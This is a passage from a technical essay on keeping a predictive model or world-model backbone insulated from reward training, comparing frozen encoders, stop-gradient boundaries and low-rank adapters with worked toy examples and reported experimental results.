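The video-prediction loss may have kept the world model's predictions accurate, since it ran alongside the other losses on clips not selected for success. Comparing the transformer's video predictions before and after phase 2 would help show whether they got worse, but Hafner and colleagues' experiments compare agents and model designs instead.

The evidence on how the researchers chose the backbone is more favourable. They compared world-model designs by speed and by how closely the generated videos resembled real ones. Their changes reduced the standard measure of the difference between generated and real videos from 306 to 57. The premise about choice allows selecting a design by the quality of its predictions, but not keeping whichever trained copy found the most diamonds.

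The last premise holds only as long as developers keep the transformer frozen. The published agent's transformer stayed frozen to the end, but the footnote gives developers with enough computing power a reason to unfreeze it. Auditing the finished weights can't rule this out, so a developer who wants to claim insulation would have to keep a fingerprint of the frozen weights and check it against the version in use.

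The simplest fix for Dreamer 4 would be to freeze the transformer at the end of phase 1 and train every head on top of it. Reward would then train only the heads. However, the transformer would never have learned to process agent tokens, and it might lack the features that the heads need.

### What a head can lack

The information a head needs may be present in a frozen backbone but hard to read, like the user's hope for rain in the earlier example, or it may be missing. Training a bigger head can solve the first problem, but the second requires another source of information or a change to the backbone. Robotics researchers have run into this limitation. In the knowledge-insulation study of robot policies, a frozen backbone did not support a working policy.

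An early test in reinforcement learning found little benefit from frozen backbones. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) modified DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two established algorithms that learn a world model. They replaced most of each algorithm's visual encoder, which turns images into features, with a frozen network trained on large image collections, and connected it to the rest with a single trainable layer. They tested networks such as CLIP, trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, trained on images alone, on ten tasks that included walking, handling objects and navigating rooms.

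Encoders trained from scratch on the task usually needed no more experience than the frozen networks, and on average they coped better with new colours, sizes and objects. Unfamiliarity with the tasks can't fully explain this, because some frozen networks had been trained on images from those tasks and also did worse. Enlarging the connection between the frozen network and the rest of the model made almost no difference, which suggests that the missing information wasn't simply hard for one layer to extract.

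The researchers looked for the cause in another task, swinging up a pendulum. World models with frozen encoders predicted how the scene would change about as accurately as the others, but they were generally worse at predicting reward. Agents with lower reward-prediction error tended to perform better (a correlation of −0.66), while error in predicting the scene was only weakly correlated with performance (−0.22, which could easily be chance). Models that learned from scratch represented situations with similar rewards by similar features, whereas the frozen ones mixed high-reward and low-reward situations together.

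Both algorithms train their encoders with the reward-prediction loss, so the from-scratch encoders could arrange their features around reward, which seems to have helped the agent. An insulated backbone lacks this benefit because it is designed to block gradients from the reward loss. The analysis covers a single task and relies on correlations, so this mechanism is plausible but unproven.

Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the earlier tests had been too mild. They put CLIP and DINOv2 into DreamerV3 in three versions: fully frozen, with the last quarter of the layers trainable, and with every layer trainable. The tasks were picking up objects from a table and driving on a simulated highway. Like Schneider and colleagues, they found no gain in learning speed, and the encoder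 trained from scratch did better when only the objects' positions changed.

The ranking changed when something that had been constant throughout training was altered. With a new table texture, the return of the from-scratch agent fell by 106%, to below that of random actions. In the driving task, fog, rain and darkness cut its return by 79% in the milder conditions and 87% in the harsher ones. The drops for the agent with a frozen DINOv2 were 6% and 33%.

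Training every layer removed much of this advantage. The fully trainable versions failed on the new table and in the harshest weather, and they had lost much of their original ability to classify photographs. Jones and colleagues found that the more of this ability a model retained, the better its agent performed in the hardest conditions. Training only the last quarter of the layers worked best in three of their four comparisons.

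So freezing can protect general knowledge that task training would otherwise overwrite. The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage comes from reward, because gradients from reconstructing images and predicting the next state also changed the trainable layers. It used only three training runs per version. Still, a developer who cares about performance would probably choose partial training, which would break the premise that nothing updates the backbone.

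### World models on frozen visual encoders

Many recent world models use no reward during training. DINO-WM, a common starting point, runs each image through a frozen DINOv2 and trains only a predictor, which learns to forecast the next image's features from the current features and an action. To choose actions, a planner tries many action sequences in the model and picks the one whose predicted features are closest to those of a goal image. The planner uses the goal only after training, when no weights change.

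Freezing the encoder prevents collapse, a failure in which a trainable encoder makes every forecast correct by giving all images the same features. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which describes a shared software platform for this research, notes that DINO-WM avoids collapse because its encoder is frozen.

The design also fits the premise about earlier training well, because DINOv2 learned from general images rather than from the task. *AnyGoal* (2026) uses this separation to test whether failures persist when the biased task recordings haven't shaped the encoder. But the predictor learns from those recordings, so if they come from skilled players or successful robots, reward may still have influenced which situations are in its training data.

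The premise about choice is easier to break, because researchers now routinely rank frozen encoders by how well they support control. *ALPS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared fifteen public encoders with a new one, also called ALPS, by training small probes to read object positions from the frozen features. CLIP's features gave errors about 44% larger than those of the ALPS encoder, which is similar in size. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, which evidently doesn't require exact object positions.

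The choice mattered less for planning than this gap suggests. On Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a block into a target position, success ranged from 84% to 90% across six encoders, a difference of three goals out of the 50 tested per encoder. The range was wider for a two-jointed arm, at 74% to 86%.

Liu and colleagues also found that improving an encoder for one use can harm another, even without reward training. They gave CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP 2, extra training that made object positions easier to read from their features. This lowered their scores on matching images with text and on naming objects by 4 to 12 points. The training had changed the features but not the language components that relied on them. ALPS lost much less, so the harm depends on how the encoder originally learned its features.

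A system with a frozen encoder can fail for reasons other than its features. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, trained predictors on five frozen encoders and tested them on simulated robot tasks. When the models predicted five steps ahead, they reliably distinguished an expert's actions from random ones only if the target was at most five to ten steps away, depending on the encoder. The tasks took 16 to 53 steps, and a predictor 81 times larger didn't extend the range.

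Even when the simulator itself replaced the world model, making predictions perfect, success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps, so better features could hardly have helped at that distance. The planner searched five steps ahead and scored each plan by its distance from a target it couldn't reach in five steps. Planning further ahead or setting closer targets helped much more than changing the encoder.

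*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports a more pessimistic result. It paired five frozen encoders with a DINO-WM-style predictor, and on Push-T all five ranked possible actions worse than a random ordering would. This is hard to reconcile with success rates near 90% on the same task, but the test started from new situations rather than frames in the training data. The predictors were also trained to forecast only one step at a time, and Alrasheed and colleagues found that training over five steps doubled the useful range for one encoder. Each encoder had a single training run, so the result applies to those particular models.

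A frozen model also can't adapt when conditions change after training, although components around it can. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) tested a frozen DINO-WM on Push-T, where its success rate fell from 78% to 54% under altered conditions. An added correction raised it to 72% without changing the world model. Other designs put new trainable layers between the frozen features and the predictor. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds an encoder on top of DINOv2's features to suppress task-irrelevant information. Such a layer can make the useful features easier to read, but if reward determines what counts as relevant, neither the layer nor a predictor that depends on it is insulated from reward.

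*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) found that encoders trained together with the predictor, rather than frozen, can avoid collapse and still leave out physical facts that planning depends on. Extra training on those facts improved both prediction and planning, especially when data was scarce.

A backbone can be insulated from reward without being frozen. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trained an encoder and predictor together from raw images, with 15 million weights in total. One loss penalizes errors in predicting the next image's features, and a second prevents collapse by keeping the features spread out. With the same computing budget for planning, the model clearly outperformed DINO-WM on Push-T and on a task with a robot arm and a cube. All its weights could change throughout training, but they could not depend on a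 reward function because the training recordings contained no rewards and neither loss used any.

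## Stop-gradient boundaries

A frozen backbone can't learn from new evidence. With a stop-gradient, the backbone can keep learning from prediction while a reward-trained head learns on top of it. The head takes the backbone's features as input, but training discards the gradient that would flow from the head's loss into the backbone.

### How the operator works

Researchers write the operator as sg, and PyTorch, a widely used software library, calls it "detach". Its definition has two parts:

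sg(z) = z, and the derivative of sg(z) with respect to z is 0

The stop-gradient operator passes z on unchanged when the network computes its output, but when the program computes gradients, it treats the result as a constant that does not depend on any earlier weights.

In the three-weight network, the reward-trained head now takes sg(z) as input instead of z, so its policy loss is −b × sg(wx). The head's weight b still rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in one step, but the shared weight and the prediction stay at 2 because the gradient on w is now zero.

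A larger w would still raise the head's output and lower the policy loss by 0.5 per unit of w, but the stop-gradient replaces this slope with zero in the update. As a result, training no longer moves every weight down the slope of one combined loss, and an update that improves the predictions can make the policy worse until the head adjusts to the new features.

A stop-gradient has an advantage over freezing when the facts change. If the true value goes from 2 to 3, the prediction loss has a gradient of −1 on w, and one step raises w to 2.2. A frozen w would stay at 2. The update would be the same under any reward function, so the backbone passes the reward-swap test as long as the data stay the same. On the next step, the reward-trained head receives the updated feature, 2.2, and its own weight goes from 0.9 to 1.34.

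A stop-gradient at z blocks the policy gradient to everything before z. Unlike freezing w, it therefore also protects the weights in front of the backbone, so the extra weight v would stay at 1 as well.

### Every path needs a cut

A stop-gradient blocks gradients only through the connection where the engineer puts it. Suppose the toy network also has a value head, which multiplies z by c = 0.5 and should predict a total reward of 3. It predicts 1, so its loss, ½(cz − 3)², has a gradient of (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1 on w. If the engineer has cut only the policy head's connection, the value loss moves w to 2.2 in one step, although the true value the network should predict is still 2.

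Reused weights are easier to overlook. Many language models use the same table of weights to turn words into features at the input and features into word probabilities at the output. If the policy head also uses this table, the policy loss can change it despite a stop-gradient on the features, because the gradient reaches the table directly through the head. In the toy network, a head that computed b × w × sg(z) would give w a gradient of −bz = −1.

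Engineers can catch both mistakes by computing the gradients of the reward-trained losses alone and checking that they are exactly zero for every backbone weight. This takes much less compute than training the system twice for a reward-swap test, but it detects only influence that reaches the backbone through gradients.

Researchers who train agents from images have put the stop-gradient boundary in different places. Denis Yarats and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, trained the image encoder with the value gradient and an image reconstruction loss, but blocked the policy gradient. Adam Stooke and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, blocked both gradients and trained the encoder only to match images that were close together in time. In most of their test environments, their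 agent did at least as well as one whose encoder learned from reward.

### Cutting inside attention

The reward-trained part of a transformer can run beside the backbone instead of on top of it. The two then exchange information at every layer, which makes the stop-gradient boundary harder to place. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) shows how to place it in a robot controller. The backbone is PaliGemma, an existing vision-language model, and a smaller "action expert" with 300 million weights produces the robot's movements. The two parts have separate weights and interact only in the attention layers.

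In attention, the model computes query, key and value vectors for each token. It compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, converts the matches into attention weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the values. An action token therefore depends on the backbone through the backbone's keys, which determine how much attention each backbone token gets, and through its values, which supply the content.

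Driess and colleagues put a stop-gradient on both. With b for backbone tokens and a for action tokens, the action tokens compute

match with backbone tokens = Qₐ × sg(K_b)ᵀ

output = Pₐb × sg(V_b) + Pₐₐ × Vₐ

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. Pₐb and Pₐₐ are the attention weights that action tokens give to backbone tokens and to each other.

A stop-gradient on the backbone tokens' values alone doesn't keep the action loss from training the backbone, because gradients also flow through the keys. In a small example, an action token divides its attention equally between a backbone token with a value of 4 and an action token with a value of 2, so its output is 3. If a higher output lowers the action loss, training can raise the backbone token's value or change its key so that it gets more than half the attention. With a query of 1 and a loss that falls by 1 for each unit of output,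 the gradients on the value and the key are both −0.5.

Stop-gradients don't restrict which tokens can attend to each other in the forward pass. An attention mask does this by setting the attention weights between chosen pairs of tokens to zero. Driess and colleagues' mask prevents backbone tokens from attending to the action expert's tokens. Without it, the backbone's outputs would depend on the action expert, and therefore on the loss that trained it, even if no gradient from that loss had changed the backbone's weights.

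A predictor that has to stay neutral needs both a mask and a stop-gradient. Dreamer 4 has only the mask, so its video predictions can't use the task as input, but the policy and reward-prediction losses still train the shared transformer in phase 2. If a system had only the stop-gradient, its backbone weights would receive no reward gradient, but its predictions could still change whenever the reward-trained part changed.

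Driess and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence that the mask matters. They compared their model with a version of HybridVLA, an earlier design in which the tokens that predict discrete actions can read the continuous ones. The HybridVLA version did much worse at putting objects in a drawer, but it also encoded actions more crudely, so the mask may not explain the whole difference.

### Protecting a robot's grasp of language

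Driess and colleagues cut the gradient from an action expert that learns to imitate recorded robot movements, without a reward function. Their experiments therefore show how a stop-gradient affects a shared backbone, but they don't measure the effect of reward.

Physical Intelligence wanted to keep robots from ignoring instructions. In one example, its earlier model π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin and picked up a piece of trash instead. The action expert starts with random weights, so its early gradients are a poor guide to how the backbone should change. The company suggests on its website that these gradients damage the backbone's ability to process language, and that the model then learns to rely on other cues.

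With the gradient cut, the backbone needs another way to learn about movement. Driess and colleagues compress each recorded movement into a short series of discrete tokens and train the backbone to predict them as if they were words. They also keep training it on image captions and questions about pictures. When the robot is running, only the action expert produces movements, because generating the tokens one at a time is too slow. Driess and colleagues consider the stop-gradient sensible only if the backbone has a direct action-prediction loss like this one.

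Each model had ten trials per task. In the drawer task, set in a kitchen that was not in the training data, the robot had to open a drawer, put three objects in it and close it. The full method scored best. Without the stop-gradient and the captions, the model had trouble following instructions. Freezing the backbone was even worse, with scores as low as 0%, because the original vision-language model had learned nothing about controlling robots.

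When the training data included captions and questions about pictures, the model followed instructions well even without the stop-gradient. But it did worse than the model with the stop-gradient at clearing a table when the researchers trained it on data from many kinds of robot. So this added data and the stop-gradient partly substitute for each other, at least for language.

The stop-gradient probably contributes little to the reported gain in training speed. On the table task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the new method to reach similar performance, but π0 also lacks the discrete action tokens and the captions. A version of π0 that predicts only discrete tokens learned about as fast as the new method, which suggests that the tokens account for most of the speedup. The new method's advantage in skill is also uncertain on some tests. On DROID, a public set of tabletop tasks,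 it scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09.

Another comparison supports the idea that randomly initialized new weights cause the damage. The Transfusion design produces continuous actions with the backbone's own weights and adds only a few new ones. It followed instructions better than π0, even though the action loss trained Transfusion's backbone directly.

Another option is to remove only the harmful part of the gradient instead of blocking all of it. The blog post *The seam debate* describes a method called AEGIS, which records typical features of the original model and computes the direction that would bring the current features back towards them. If the action gradient would push a layer's weights the opposite way, AEGIS subtracts the opposing component. For example, if an update would move two weights by (1, −1) and the protective direction is (0, 1), AEGIS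 changes the update to (1, 0).

According to the post, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on a test of questions about images from 60.15% to 57.36%, while AEGIS kept it at 60.23%. AEGIS removed less than 1% of the gradient on average, but training took about 40% longer. It has no results on whether the robot completes its tasks, according to the post. A method like this would also let most of the reward gradient through if used with a policy loss, so the backbone would fail the reward-swap test even if its accuracy on the chosen questions stayed the same.

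### Cutting the policy gradient

*FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) tested the stop-gradient boundary with an actual reward. Its network takes four glimpses of an image, each sharp in the centre and coarser towards the edges, like human vision. A memory combines the glimpses into one map of features. A task head uses this map to predict what the image shows, and a policy head uses it to choose where to look next.

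The reward for a glimpse is how much it reduces the prediction loss. If a second glimpse raises the probability of the correct label from 0.1 to 0.8, the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.22, so the reward is 2.08. The program rescales the rewards within each batch and then makes locations with above-average rewards more likely.

Two stop-gradients confine the policy loss to the policy head. One is on the policy head's input features. The other is on the reward, which is computed from the task head's predictions and would otherwise give the policy loss a second path into the backbone. Only the prediction loss trains the backbone, the memory and the task head.

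Hassler and colleagues then removed the stop-gradient on the features. The scores for digits hidden among letters and for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are percentages of correct answers. ADE20K and COCO-Stuff require a label for every pixel, and their scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 100.

| Training | Digits | ImageNet | ADE20K | COCO-Stuff |
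|---|---|---|---|---|
| With stop-gradient | 99.3 | 61.6 | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| Without | 98.8 | 25.5 | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| Without, very small policy head | 95.1 | 61.4 | 23.1 | 24.1 |
| Without, policy kept less certain | 99.3 | 61.9 | 23.8 | 23.5 |

(The ImageNet runs cover only half of the usual training, to save computing time.)

Letting the policy gradient into the backbone lowered the ImageNet score by 36 points and the scores on the two pixel-labelling tasks by at least a quarter. Yet the policy was rewarded for better predictions, so its objective did not conflict with the predictor's. A policy gradient can evidently damage a shared backbone even when the reward does not favour false answers.

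Bad choices of location can't account for the 36-point drop in accuracy without the stop-gradient. The first glimpse is always at the centre of the image, whatever the policy does, and after that glimpse the ImageNet model trained without the stop-gradient was already at 21.4%, against 52.1% for the model trained with it. Hassler and colleagues also gave the locations chosen by each policy to a separate frozen model. On ImageNet, locations from the policy trained without the stop-gradient improved that model's accuracy by 1.4 points over random locations, compared with 2.5 points for the other policy. On the remaining datasets, the two policies were about equally useful.

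Gradient clipping might also have caused the damage. Many training programs use clipping to shrink the whole update when the gradient is too large, so a huge policy gradient could also shrink the part of the update that comes from prediction. However, the ImageNet model had already fallen behind by the fourth pass through the data, before clipping appeared in the training logs. In an earlier set of shorter runs, models without the stop-gradient reached 24.4% with clipping and 23.1% without it, while the model with the stop-gradient reached 49.0%.

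Smaller optimizer steps are also an unlikely explanation. The experiments used AdamW, which divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so one very large gradient can shrink many later steps. In a run on ADE20K that fell behind, this measure stayed within a factor of about 1.5 of its value in the run with the stop-gradient. It differed by more, up to a factor of about 2, in variants that kept learning normally.

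That leaves the direct effect of the policy gradient on the backbone. Hassler and colleagues found that this gradient arrives in rare, large bursts once the policy becomes nearly certain where to look. They derived a limit on its size for a single choice of location:

gradient size ≤ (λ / B) × |r| × ‖J‖ × √2 × (1 − π)

Here λ is the weight of the policy loss, B is the batch size and r is the rescaled reward. J describes how strongly the policy head responds to a change in the features, and π is the probability the policy assigned to the location it chose.

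The last factor, 1 − π, explains the bursts. When a policy gives one location a probability of 0.99 and chooses it, 1 − π is 0.01. In the rare cases when it chooses another location, 1 − π is at least 0.99, so the limit is about 100 times higher. The factor ‖J‖ can also grow during training and make the bursts larger. It corresponds to b in the three-weight network, where a larger b meant a stronger push on w.

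The last two rows of the table fit this account. One variant had a policy head with only 129 weights, and the other included a loss that kept the policy from becoming too certain. Both recovered most of the lost performance without a stop-gradient. They roughly matched the standard model on ImageNet but fell short on the pixel-labelling tasks. Most of these figures come from single runs, and Hassler and colleagues say the exact mechanism needs more research.

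The stop-gradient may make the policy slightly worse at choosing locations. When the separate frozen model received the chosen locations, the less certain policy trained without the stop-gradient did slightly better than the standard one on all four datasets. On COCO-Stuff, for example, it improved the score by 1.3 points over random locations, compared with 0.8 for the standard policy. Letting the policy shape the features may have helped it choose, although the extra loss could also have contributed.

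Reward still affects this backbone despite the stop-gradient, because the policy decides which parts of each image the backbone sees during training. After full training, the ImageNet model scored 68.5% with its own policy but 63.3% with random locations. A model trained on random locations scored 66.3% when given the learned policy's locations. Hassler and colleagues conclude that the backbone specialises in the kind of glimpses its policy chooses. A different reward would probably have produced different glimpses and therefore different backbone weights, even with no policy gradient reaching the backbone.

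### When the backbone needs the blocked gradient

Cutting a value gradient had the opposite effect in a study of mathematical reasoning. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to search through a tree of partial solutions. A value head reads the backbone's features and gives each partial solution a score between 0 and 1. Its training target is

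V = distance from the start / (distance from the start + distance to the nearest correct answer)

A program checks which final answers are correct, and the distances are between points computed from the backbone's own features. A partial solution 3 units from the start and 1 unit from a correct answer has a target of 0.75. (Xia and colleagues measure distance in hyperbolic space, which expands quickly away from its centre and so has room for a tree's many branches.)

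One experiment compared a version in which the value loss could train the backbone with one in which a stop-gradient confined that loss to the value head. The policy loss trained the backbone in both. On MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, the version with the stop-gradient averaged 67.2%, compared with 76.4% for the version without it. The stop-gradient version stayed closer to the original model's behaviour early in training, but it stopped improving sooner and its value head was less accurate.

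Xia and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the value loss made progress towards an answer easier to read from the features, which also helped the model write solutions. They don't report how much results vary between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The experiment measures success at a rewarded task, not whether the value gradient made the model's probabilities more or less accurate on other subjects. The policy gradient also reached both backbones, so neither was insulated.

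Some robotics results also count against the stop-gradient. According to *The seam debate*, the technical report for Wall-OSS-0.5, a four-billion-weight robot model, compares several training methods on five tasks. All of them started from a backbone with no training on robot actions, and the gradient was again an imitation gradient.

| Training method | Average task progress (%) |
|---|---|
| Discrete and continuous action losses both train the backbone | 57.0 |
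| Stop-gradient at first, then both losses | 49.6 |
| Continuous action loss only | 36.6 |
| Stop-gradient throughout | 31.9 |

The version with the stop-gradient did worst of the four. It also didn't noticeably protect the backbone's existing knowledge, since all four versions answered questions about images about equally well. The gradient it blocked was fairly small, accounting for only about 5% of the changes to the backbone after early training in the full recipe.

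The post attributes the result to the backbone's lack of earlier training on actions. That can't be the whole explanation, because Driess and colleagues also started from a vision-language model with no robot training and found that the stop-gradient helped. But they weighted the discrete and continuous action losses equally, while Wall-OSS gave the discrete loss a weight of 0.01 and the continuous one a weight of 1. If the stop-gradient version of Wall-OSS used the same weights, its backbone might have learned too little about actions from the discrete loss alone. This is only a possibility, because optimizers such as AdamW partly cancel differences in weight.

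All these cases depend on whether another loss trains the backbone to represent the information the head needs. For example, a household robot's backbone might receive a camera image and the battery level, but learn only to predict the next image. The battery level rarely affects what the camera sees, so the backbone may leave it out of its features. The policy head needs the battery level to decide when to recharge, but with a stop-gradient in place, no loss trains the backbone to keep it, and training the head longer won't help.

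The designers could solve this by also training the backbone to predict the next battery level. The head would then get the information it needs, and the backbone would learn how the battery behaves without learning whether a low battery is good or bad. Letting the policy loss into the backbone would also solve the problem, but the backbone would no longer be insulated from the reward gradient.

FoAViS seems to meet this condition because features that help it recognise an image also help it decide where to look next. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, no other loss trained the features that the value loss had trained. A predictor trained on as wide a range of facts as LawZero proposes would probably encode much of what an agent needs, so a stop-gradient might reduce the agent's performance only slightly. None of these experiments used such a predictor.

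The replacement loss can reintroduce the influence of reward on the backbone. Driess and colleagues train the backbone on discrete tokens that encode the same movements it would have learned from the blocked gradient. This does not interfere with their goal of preserving the backbone's knowledge of language. But if a reward-trained policy produced the recorded movements, the backbone would learn to predict that policy's choices, and its weights would depend on the reward despite the stop-gradient.

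## Adapters on a frozen model

A head can only use the features that the backbone gives it. If those features aren't good enough, engineers can add a few trainable weights, called an adapter, inside the backbone while the original weights stay frozen. Training the adapter on reward can change the features that every head receives, but switching the adapter off restores the original model.

### Low-rank adapters

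The most common kind comes from *LoRA* (2021), which introduced low-rank adaptation for language models. A network layer keeps most of its weights in a matrix W, a grid of numbers that turns one list of features into another. Low-rank adaptation freezes W and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has n rows and m columns, B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and m columns. The number r is called the rank, and engineers choose a small one. (In practice a fixed scaling factor also multiplies BA.)

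A rank-r adapter for an n × m matrix has r × (n + m) trainable weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) mentions a typical width of 4,096 and uses a rank of 8. A square matrix of that width has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, while its adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights than full fine-tuning, which updates the whole model.

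A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. During training, gradients pass through the frozen matrices to reach adapters in earlier layers, as they passed through w to reach v in the toy network. The program skips only the gradient for W. Skipping it reduces the computation per training step to slightly more than two thirds of what full fine-tuning needs, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025).

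In the three-weight network, the matrix W is the single number w = 2. The adapter adds d = BA, starting from B = 0 and A = 1, so the feature is z = (w + d)x and the policy loss is −b(w + d)x. With w frozen, the gradient on B is −bAx = −0.5. The gradient on A is zero because A has no effect while B is zero. One gradient step of size 0.2 raises B to 0.1, so d is also 0.1. The feature and the prediction are both 2.1 with the adapter on and 2.0 with it off.

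### On, off and merged

Repeating the step with the opposite reward gives d = −0.1. The result of the reward-swap test then depends on how the developer runs the model.

| How the model runs | Prediction, original reward | Prediction, opposite reward |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter off | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Adapter on | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Adapter merged into w | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The frozen weight w passes the test, but the predictor passes only if the adapter is off for every query. With the adapter on, the prediction is as wrong as when the policy loss changed w directly.

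*DAgent* (2025) notes that developers can either merge a trained adapter into the original weights or keep it as a separate module. Merging means adding BA to W once and storing the result. The merged model has no extra matrices to compute, so it runs as fast as the original, but the adapter can no longer be switched off. Subtracting it later may not restore the original weights exactly, because computers round them. In a format that keeps three digits, 9.96 plus 0.104 becomes 10.1, and subtracting 0.104 again gives 10.0. A developer who may need the original predictor should therefore keep an untouched copy.

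Switching the adapter off restores the original predictor only if the rest of the predictor has not changed. If the developer trains the prediction head with the adapter on, the head's weight a falls to about 0.952 to offset the larger feature, as before. With the adapter off, the same head then predicts 1.905. The original weight w can also change if it keeps learning from the prediction loss while the adapter is on. The prediction of 2.1 is too high, so one step lowers w to 1.98. The reward has then changed w even though w received no gradient from the policy loss. To avoid this, the developer can freeze the whole predictor or train it only with the adapter off.

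The adapter's influence can also remain in the keys and values that language models usually store for text they have already read, to avoid recomputing them. If a model reads a document with the adapter on and then answers a question with it off, the stored vectors still carry the adapter's effect unless the program clears them.

Separate adapters are practical at scale. Thinking Machines Lab points out that one server can hold a single copy of the original weights along with many adapters, and run several versions of the model at once. A predictor and a reward-trained component could share nearly all their weights this way, but switching off a new adapter can't undo any earlier reward training of the original weights.

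### Training a language model to sample explanations

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) built a system close to this arrangement in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. One language model assigns probabilities to text, and a fine-tuned copy learns to write text that is probable under the first model. Bengio and colleagues cite this work when they describe the Explainer as a learned proposal model, and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both papers.

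The task is to fill in the missing middle of a text. In one example, a story begins with "The cat was hungry" (X) and ends with "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry" (Y), and the model has to supply what happened in between (Z). A language model generates text from left to right, so it can easily continue X, but the continuation may not fit Y. Chains of reasoning have the same structure, with a question as X, an answer as Y and the reasoning as Z.

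The probabilities of a language model p define which middles are plausible. By Bayes' rule,

p(Z | X, Y) = p(XZY) / (sum of p(XZ′Y) over every possible middle Z′)

Suppose there are only two possible middles. The model gives "She ate a mouse" a probability of 0.2 after X, and the ending a probability of 0.3 after that. For "She went outside", the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.025. The products are 0.06 and 0.02, so the first middle has a probability of 0.06 / 0.08 = 75% given the ending, up from 20% without it. With real text, there are far too many possible middles to compute the sum in the denominator. The model can score any particular middle, but it can't directly sample middles according to their probabilities given the ending.

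Hu and colleagues therefore train a sampler, q, using a GFlowNet (generative flow network). This kind of reinforcement learning trains a model to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward, here p(XZY), whereas ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. In the example, a reward-maximising sampler would always write that the cat ate a mouse, while a perfect GFlowNet would write it 75% of the time.

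The training objective avoids the impossible sum by comparing two texts at a time. Take a short middle and a longer one that extends it. The sampler has the right proportions if

R(short) × P(continue to long) × P(stop after long) = R(long) × P(stop after short)

R is the reward, and the probabilities come from the sampler. Both texts begin with the short one, so the probability of generating that shared part cancels, as does the sum over all middles. The loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right, summed over every pair of stopping points in a text.

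Suppose the short text has a reward of 0.02 and the long one 0.06. The sampler stops after the short text with probability 0.2, adds the next word with probability 0.5, and then stops with probability 0.9. The left side is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.009 and the right side is 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.012, so the loss is (ln 0.75)² = 0.083. Raising the probability of the next word to two thirds makes the sides equal. The sampler then produces the long text three times as often as the short one, which matches the ratio of their rewards.

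This loss can reach zero for every text at once, so the texts used for training don't have to come from the current sampler. Hu and colleagues train on a mix of the sampler's own output, more random or more focused variations of it, and stored texts from earlier in training.

The sampler starts as a copy of the judge, and in all the experiments only low-rank adapters are trainable. Hu and colleagues chose adapters to reduce the hardware needed, not to protect the judge. In one experiment, the base model, GPT-2 XL, had 1.5 billion weights and the adapter had 80 million. Since the sampler's frozen weights are identical to the judge's, a single stored model could in principle serve as both, with the adapter on for writing and off for judging.

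If the adapter stayed on while the model computed the reward, training could reduce the loss by changing the judge. In the example above, lowering the long text's reward from 0.06 to 0.045 would also make the two sides equal. The judge would then assign the long text a lower probability only because the sampler rarely produced it.

Some experiments changed the judge's original weights. For the story task, no available model was good at recognising plausible stories, so Hu and colleagues first trained every weight of the judge, GPT-2 Large, on a collection of stories using ordinary prediction. In another experiment, they added an optional step in which the judge learns from explanations written by the sampler. This lets the sampler influence the judge's weights, with no stop-gradient or freezing to prevent it. On a task of classifying film reviews as subjective or objective, the step raised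 accuracy from 71.4% to 75.2% with 10 labelled reviews but lowered it from 81.1% to 78.7% with 20.

### What the sampler learned

Hu and colleagues showed the difference between matching probabilities and maximising reward by asking GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, for random whole numbers between 0 and 100. The model produced some numbers much more often than others. PPO, a common reward-maximising algorithm, trained it to give valid numbers but did not remove this bias, because when every valid number earns the same reward, evening out their probabilities doesn't increase the reward. GFlowNet training made the distribution almost perfectly even. The KL divergence, the standard measure of its distance from the target, fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

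On the story task, GPT-4 rated the coherence of completed stories from 1 to 5. Stories from prompting averaged 2.4, those from supervised fine-tuning 2.7, and those from the GFlowNet sampler 3.4. The human-written originals scored 4.3. On film reviews, the sampler wrote ten short reasons for each review, the judge gave an answer after each reason, and the majority answer was used. With 20 labelled reviews, the majority answer was correct 81.1% of the time, compared with 69.1% for supervised fine-tuning. With 50, supervised fine-tuning was slightly more accurate.

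The largest gains came on sums such as 6 − 0 − 4 − 8. The model could use a calculator that handled only two numbers at a time, so it had to plan the steps. Training used 1,050 sums of three or four numbers, all with answers and 50 with worked solutions as well. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with 20 examples | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
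| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
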